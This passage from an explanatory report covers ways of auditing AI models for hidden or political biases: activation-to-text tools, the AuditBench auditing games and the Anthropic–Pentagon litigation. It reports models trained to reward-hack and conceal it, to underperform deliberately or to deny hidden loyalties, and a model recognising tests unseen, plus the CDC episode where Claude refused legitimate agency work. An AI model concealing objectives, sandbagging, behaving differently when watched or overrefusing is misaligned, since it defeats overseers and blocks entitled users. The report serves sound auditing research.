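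A *natural language autoencoder* doesn't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one for Claude from two copies of the model. The first copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a written explanation z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average of

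|h − reconstructor(z)|²

A smaller distance means that more of the activation was preserved when it was converted into words and back. Before this training, the two copies were trained on text summaries and could rebuild 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations. After this training, they could rebuild 60 to 80 per cent.

The formula doesn't require explanations to be true, and many contain invented details. For example, when Claude read a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more often true. So if several explanations of our leaflet mention "government messaging on defence", the theme is worth following up, but a reference to a specific press release probably isn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims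 about the text but not claims about what the model was working out, since nobody knows the right answers to those.

Another worry is *text inversion*, in which the tool may infer from the activation what text the model is reading and then comment on that text, as a person could without access to the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by putting identical text through three models, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The explanations differed, so they must have drawn on something besides the text. A political audit would need a similar control, because a request for a leaflet against conscription already contains the topic and the stance.

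Oracles also give answers without confidence estimates. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate confidence, also using secret words. Having the oracle score each possible answer worked best when the auditor could list them. Otherwise, the best measure was how often twenty answers agreed. The first method might suit political stances, which are easy to list. Agreement among answers would not expose an error that the oracle makes every time.

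Progress has been uneven. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training in four ways to reduce vagueness and invention, and report marginal gains in capability. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, got better results by using several layers and positions at once, but found that longer training could make the tools worse at some auditing tasks.

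Even so, these tools have already found things that questioning would probably have missed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. Well before the reply began, the explanations kept describing the user as a native Russian speaker. That led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They could prove that the cause was accidental because they could search the training data. The same steps might show whether a political slant was an accident.

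The tool also helps detect when a model recognises a test without mentioning it, a problem raised in the previous section. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but the tool's explanation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across many transcripts, such signs were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. An auditor could use the tool to find and discard political questions that look too much like tests.

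### Auditing games

The best way to test these methods is to hide something in a model and see who finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks and colleagues did this in 2025. They trained a model to pursue *reward hacking*, earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model with auditing tools without knowing the objective, and three found it. In a later auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

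Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and people who know the answer can't play again. Researchers have therefore replaced the teams with AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate the model from the 2025 game. Agents with the activation-to-text tool beat the alternatives and sometimes succeeded without the training data, which earlier automated investigators had needed. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they won only 12 to 15 per cent of the time, though this was four to five times as often as the alternatives.

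AuditBench expands the game to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Two of the behaviours are close to embedded positions: a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and scepticism about AI regulation that appears when someone asks about particular laws. The researchers instilled each behaviour by training on either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess to it, using a milder or a stronger method.

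An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and at the end it made ten guesses. It won if any of them was right:

| Tools | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus the same help with having it write users' messages | 53.2% |
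| Chat, plus the same help with choosing how its replies begin | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any of these three without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best sets of tools use only inputs and outputs. White-box tools helped with some models and got in the way with others, depending on how the researchers had trained them:

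| How the behaviour was trained in | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Little change |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the models in the first row and 22.2 per cent with those in the last. An auditor usually doesn't know which row a commercial model resembles.

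White-box tools could still make a large difference in individual cases. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the chat-only agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. A feature dictionary raised this to 8 by drawing attention to features about regulation and criticism of government, and activation oracles raised it to 14. Two of the black-box tools reached 15. None of the white-box tools helped with another hidden behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, the imaginary users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

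Sheshadri and colleagues looked into why good evidence often failed to help the agents. Some agents hardly used their tools. Others followed false leads, especially with honesty steering, which made models claim faults they didn't have. Some had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, as when Petri's summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic and the agents took this for flattery. A human investigator, or a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, might do better with the same tools.

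The benchmark measures how often agents find a hidden behaviour in 56 models that all have one. It doesn't measure how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model without one, and a successful run can include up to nine wrong guesses without penalty. False positives matter a great deal in a political audit, because if a tool reports hidden loyalties in every model, its reports aren't evidence that any particular model has them.

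### Do planted behaviours resemble accidental ones?

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than positions a model picks up in ordinary training. Planting takes a short burst of training on one subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence by Minder and colleagues that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activity. A position that builds up over months of ordinary training may be more widely spread and fainter. AuditBench's models displayed their behaviours clearly more often than the original Llama did, whereas a political slant might consist of a slightly weaker paragraph in one leaflet out of ten.

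In another respect, planted behaviours are harder to find than accidental ones, because the researchers trained their models to deny them, and nobody trains a model to deny a slant that nobody has noticed. Behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers, such as flattery, were easy to find with chat alone. Auditors may therefore be able to find an accidental position that appears in ordinary answers without white-box tools, provided they think to ask about it.

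Auditors can use Chinese models as a test they didn't build themselves. Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions on 12 sensitive topics and asked them of two Qwen3 models, which often answered falsely but sometimes correctly. They compared each answer with facts that one American model, GPT-4.1 mini, supplied and another checked. Then they tried several ways of telling the false answers from the true ones.

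The simplest method, showing each model its own answer as though another model had written it and asking whether it was accurate, worked well. It was nearly as reliable as asking GPT-4.1 mini. Extra honesty training on unrelated subjects improved these judgments for the smaller model but not for the larger one. Asking a model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate was less reliable, and the smaller Qwen model answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

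Linear probes came close to self-judgment with the smaller model and did worse with the larger one, but they take less compute to run. Their training data was unrelated to China and consisted of pairs in which the model gave the same true statement after being told to be accurate or inaccurate. The probes could still flag false answers about the Uyghurs, which suggests that the models represent these answers as false.

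These results are encouraging, but the task was easier because the researchers knew which topics to test and left out answers that were hard to classify. Also, if Casademunt and colleagues are right that developers trained the restrictions in, the restrictions are deliberate, and are natural only in the sense that no auditor planted them.

The probe's success also depends on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it answers. If a model had learned only the official account in pretraining, there would probably be no conflict for the probe to find. The same method might help to separate a trained restriction from an inherited position. It can't do much with opinions, which aren't true or false, so it won't detect a model that argues better for conscription than against it.

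Auditors could build more realistic test cases from the experiment by Waight and colleagues on Chinese state-scripted news. Fortune (2026) reports that after training on 64,000 such articles, their small Llama model described China as democratic, whereas the original model had called it an autocracy. The model picked up this position from the articles rather than from a written list of opinions, much as a commercial model might, but the researchers know exactly where it came from. A benchmark that combined such models with others trained on neutral news would measure both missed positions and false alarms.

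### What the laboratories use now

The two best-known interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long hoped to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. The team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

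One reason to look inside models is that their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they do. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic's investigations of misconduct by models, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions, also often depend on what the model was representing internally when it acted.

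Anthropic already runs monitors based on activation-to-text tools on its models in production. They are meant to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, not political slant in particular. Even for that purpose, the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

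## What deployers and overseers are able to check

Deployers and overseers can learn different things about an embedded position because they have access to different evidence. A hospital that rents a model can send requests, read the answers and study whatever the developer has published, but it can't use methods that examine the model's internals, because those need the weights. A defence ministry can negotiate for more access, and a court can order a company to hand over its emails.

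### Levels of access

| Access | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, such as a chat app | How the finished product answers particular requests on a particular day | Whether a slant comes from the weights, a hidden system prompt, a filter or a web search |
| Developer interface, where a customer writes the system prompt and can send thousands of requests | How often a slant appears, and how much the customer's own instructions change it | Whether the provider adds filters of its own; how the model behaves in untested conditions |
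| Weights | Whether the slant remains without the provider's filters, and how easily retraining removes it | Whether anyone intended it; whether the copy that customers rent is the same |
| Training records and staff | What the developer wanted, who else asked for it, and which examples and scores it used | Whether the training worked as intended; decisions that nobody wrote down |

Records can't replace weights, even where they are more informative. An investigator who had every internal memo but couldn't run the model would know how the company wanted it to behave, but not whether it behaves that way.

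*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. Part of its argument is the familiar one that questioning a model leaves some inputs untested and produces unreliable explanations. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a request would alter the answer most. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to bring out behaviour that earlier training had suppressed. For example, if training on a few dozen harmless leaflets made a model write freely against Thai conscription, the model probably already had the ability and post-training had discouraged its use.

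Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, code, data and the developer's own test results, which they call *outside-the-box* access. This helps an auditor trace a fault to its source and choose better tests.

Developers make two main arguments against giving outsiders access to model weights and training details. The first is security, because nobody can recall leaked weights, and anyone who has them can remove the safety tuning along with any political refusals. The second is trade secrets, since the choice of data and the details of post-training are much of what a competitor would want to copy. A developer could add that the benefit of access is uncertain, because the most successful tools in the AuditBench experiments used only inputs and outputs.

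Security is a good reason not to send the weights to every customer, but a weaker reason not to let a few auditors use them under supervision. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work through a restricted interface or on the developer's premises, under legal duties of confidentiality like those of auditors in other industries. Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, because an auditor who learns a training method can't forget it. Records help most in showing whether anyone intended a behaviour, which AuditBench didn't test. It tested whether agents could find planted behaviours.

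None of this gives the hospital its own access. At best, the hospital could read the conclusions of an auditor who had access and check that they are about the version it rents.

### What the published documents disclose

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, short documents that state what a model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. The system cards released with today's large models are much longer descendants of these and mostly report test results. A model specification states what the developer was aiming for, so it is useful to read the two together. If a specification says the model should not volunteer political opinions, a deployer can look in the system card for a measurement of how often it does so anyway, and ask the developer for one if there is none.

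Neither document usually contains the instructions that human judges followed, the mix of example answers, or how strongly the model was optimised for high scores. The documents may also describe a different version of the model from the one a customer uses, as happens when a developer tailors one for government.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures how much companies disclose. Its 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored them on 100 indicators on topics such as data, computing power, usage and monitoring. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, but the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the 2025 edition changed some indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about training data, which an outsider would need to trace an inherited position.

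The index gives developers credit for disclosing information, whatever that information shows. A developer could earn a high score with a thoroughly one-sided model if it documented the model well. A high score means that a deployer has more information, but it can't replace testing the model's answers.

### A "black box" at the Pentagon

The fullest public argument about these limits comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and national security users had dedicated models called Claude Gov from March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the department always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

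In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk.

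A four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the reasons. Michael wrote that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model in the middle of an operation, and that Claude might "drift", in that its performance could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

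These worries concern the model's weights, but the dispute was over a contract. According to the California order, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on the department and couldn't see how the department used the model. Signing the new terms would not have changed Claude's weights. The government's lawyers more or less accepted this when they told the court that, whatever the contract allowed, Anthropic could still "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance".

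### The CDC's refusals

The government also relied on a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

Anthropic trains Claude not to help anyone make biological weapons, and people who study outbreaks have to ask about dangerous germs. That probably explains the refusals, though other safety training could have caused them. The judge found no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or was unhappy with the solution.

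The incident gives some support to both sides. A restriction that Anthropic had trained into Claude for good reasons blocked legitimate public work, and the CDC needed the company's help to fix the problem. But the CDC's staff could see that Claude had refused. If it had answered every question but left out an inconvenient study without saying so, they might never have noticed.

### Two courts, two laws

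On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The judge found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static. It can't change by itself, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down remotely. Anthropic has to train a new model to make changes, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use. They send the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

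This dispelled the fear that Anthropic would tamper with Claude mid-operation. The fear of a hidden bias was harder to dismiss, because a bias could already be in the weights on delivery. But the judge found that the department's record didn't discuss its ability to test each model, or explain why testing wouldn't be enough to find drift or hidden biases. This finding concerns what officials had considered, so it doesn't mean the tests would have caught everything.

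The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Officials' remaining objection was that they couldn't trust Anthropic after its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the judge concluded that they had unlawfully punished the company for its speech. Other conduct also fitted poorly with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael was still sending Anthropic contract language, with a note that the two sides were "very close".

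Hegseth had made a parallel designation under a different law. That designation can be reviewed only by the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on limits that Anthropic admits it trains into Claude. These had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute over an overseas operation then left the department unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. Anthropic says the department misunderstood that episode, and the California judge found it undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

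The law in the California case defines a supply chain risk as one where an "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took the broader wording to include a company with good motives. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account on a small news site, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

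On this reading, ordinary safety tuning can count as manipulation, at least when it makes a model decline something the department wants. A developer's effort to make its model politically even-handed could also count, if officials wanted a partisan answer. The CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what might count as a risk.

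Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the law, such as "sabotage", and thought it covered only subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress hadn't meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. (Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, describes her as arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition, which looks like a mistake.) Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

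The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The courts do disagree about the officials' motive. The California judge found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while the Washington majority thought they had acted because the company refused a contract term.

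On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

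### Can testing replace trust?

The department's best argument starts from how little a test can rule out, especially when the developer knows what it trained the model to do and the tester doesn't. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. If testing leaves a doubt that nobody can remove, it makes sense to ask who had the opportunity to exploit it.

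Freezing the weights doesn't fully solve this problem, because a model that never changes soon falls behind. The majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". But each new version gives the developer another chance to add a restriction. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, on the "very real prospect of new red lines". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration's position, Thayer (2026) says that commanders face real uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses.

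Anthropic's best reply is that all of this applies to every supplier. If tests can't find a hidden bias in Claude, they can't find one in its replacement either. A supplier that signs whatever the department asks may still deliver a model with positions that nobody intended. The department can also keep the old version running until a new one has passed its tests. Anthropic had announced its two red lines and argued for them openly for months, which a company planning to add secret ones would be unlikely to do. A customer who still has doubts can stop buying, as Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court, without declaring the company a danger to national security.

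Testing can probably replace much of the trust that a buyer would otherwise have to place in a developer. Tests can show whether a given version does the tasks a user expects to give it, and the developer can't change the weights afterward if it has no access to them. Tests can't rule out a deliberately hidden trigger, so a buyer with specific evidence of bad faith is right to want more than tests. Public criticism of a customer doesn't meet that standard, because it is poor evidence that a company would sabotage its own product, especially when discovery would ruin the company.

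Buyers can also reduce how much they need to trust a model by limiting the damage it can do. If a second developer's model takes over whenever the first one refuses, an unexpected refusal causes a delay of a few seconds. This works much less well for slanted answers, because nothing triggers the switch. Someone could compare both models' answers to important questions, but both may have the same slant.

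The argument from static weights holds only for a model on systems that the developer can't reach. A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually has to take the provider's word that the version hasn't changed.

### An audit a hospital could run

A hospital can still learn a lot with a developer interface and a few weeks' work. In this invented example, a public hospital wants to build a rented model into its patient app, which will answer questions and help people write letters and prepare for appointments. Abortion and assisted dying are both legal where the hospital is.

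The hospital first decides which of the model's positions matter. A reluctance to discuss abortion could harm a patient, but the model's views on tariffs can't do much harm. Doctors, chaplains and patients' groups choose five subjects on which a slant might affect someone's care: assisted dying, abortion, contraception for teenagers, refusing a blood transfusion, and complaints about the hospital. A separate test checks the model's answers about vaccines against clinical guidelines.

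Next, the staff write pairs of opposed requests like those patients would send. In one pair, a daughter wants help with a letter to her mother's doctor about her mother's request for assisted dying, which the daughter supports in one version and opposes in the other. In the abortion pair, one patient has decided to end a pregnancy and another to continue hers against her partner's wishes, and both ask what to raise at their appointment. For complaints, the staff instead pair one about their own hospital with one about a private clinic.

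The staff prepare 200 differently worded requests for each side of each subject, with spelling mistakes and in the languages their patients speak. If the model fully helps one side 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent, this test has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The requests need to differ substantially, because 200 near-copies provide less evidence than 200 distinct requests.

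Then they send every request under three system prompts: the hospital's own, a bare one that says only that the model works in a patient app, and the hospital's with an added sentence asking for even-handedness. This produces 6,000 answers, which cost $120 at an assumed two cents each. An AI model from another developer grades all the answers, and two staff members with different views on these subjects each check 300 of them. At two minutes an answer, each person spends ten hours checking, so staff time costs more than the answers.

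The results for assisted dying might look like this:

| System prompt | Full help, daughter supports | Full help, daughter opposes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own | 150 of 200 (75%) | 184 of 200 (92%) | 17 points |
| Bare | 178 of 200 (89%) | 182 of 200 (91%) | 2 points |
| Hospital's own, plus even-handedness | 156 of 200 (78%) | 184 of 200 (92%) | 14 points |

The margin of error on the first gap is about 7 points either way, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It is 15 points smaller under the bare prompt, with a margin of about 9, which suggests that the hospital's own instructions cause most of it. The staff reread the instructions and find a line telling the model never to discuss ways of ending one's life. They wrote it to protect suicidal patients, but the model also applied it to a lawful medical service.

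The added sentence about even-handedness barely helped because it left that line in place. A better correction would tell the model how to handle questions about assisted dying while keeping the protection for patients in crisis. The staff should then rerun the assisted dying requests, along with a set of messages from suicidal patients to check whether the model's answers to them have become less safe.

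If the bare prompt had produced the same gap, the cause would more likely have been in the weights or in the provider's filters. The hospital couldn't have removed it, but it could have asked the developer about it, passed such requests to a nurse, or tried another supplier.

With five subjects, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23), so the staff should confirm any gap with new requests.

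The audit is much less useful if nobody repeats it. The hospital should ask for a dated version of the model that the provider promises not to change, save all the answers, and rerun every request before moving to a new version. If both versions were available for a month, staff could compare them side by side. Rerunning a small batch of the requests every week might also reveal unannounced changes.

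The written findings should include the version, the dates, the system prompts, the number of refusals on each side, how often the human checkers disagreed with the AI grader, and what the staff left out. This audit covers single requests, so it can't show whether the app would become more partisan over a long conversation. The hospital could publish most of its requests so that others can repeat the work, but it should keep some back so that no developer can train on the full set.

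A ministry could follow the same plan with other subjects. A labour ministry might test letters about strikes, and an immigration ministry might test help with appeals against its own decisions. But a ministry has a stake in the answers, and its staff may see the government's policy as neutral and criticism of it as biased. An independent body such as a national audit office should therefore choose the pairs, or at least approve them.

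### What the hospital would have to ask

Even after a perfect audit of this kind, the hospital wouldn't know whether someone at the company had decided that the model should discourage abortion, or whether a government had asked for it. It could learn that only from the guidelines, internal messages and people involved. The California judge worked out what American officials had been thinking by reading their memos and emails, and an inquiry into a developer's intentions would need the same kind of evidence.

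The hospital also could not tell which other models had produced the training examples or the scores, and those models may have passed on their preferences. The developer should have a record of which models were used. Finding out whether the model recognises the hospital's requests as a test would require examining its internal activity, and even then the answer would be uncertain.

Which stage of training introduced a slant may be the easiest of these questions to answer without revealing anything valuable. The developer could run the hospital's 400 requests about assisted dying on the finished model and on saved copies from earlier in post-training, then return only the answers. If the gap were absent after the first round of fine-tuning but present after reinforcement learning, the developer would know to look for the cause in the training between those two points. The hospital would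 have to trust that the developer had used the right copies, unless an outside auditor watched the test.
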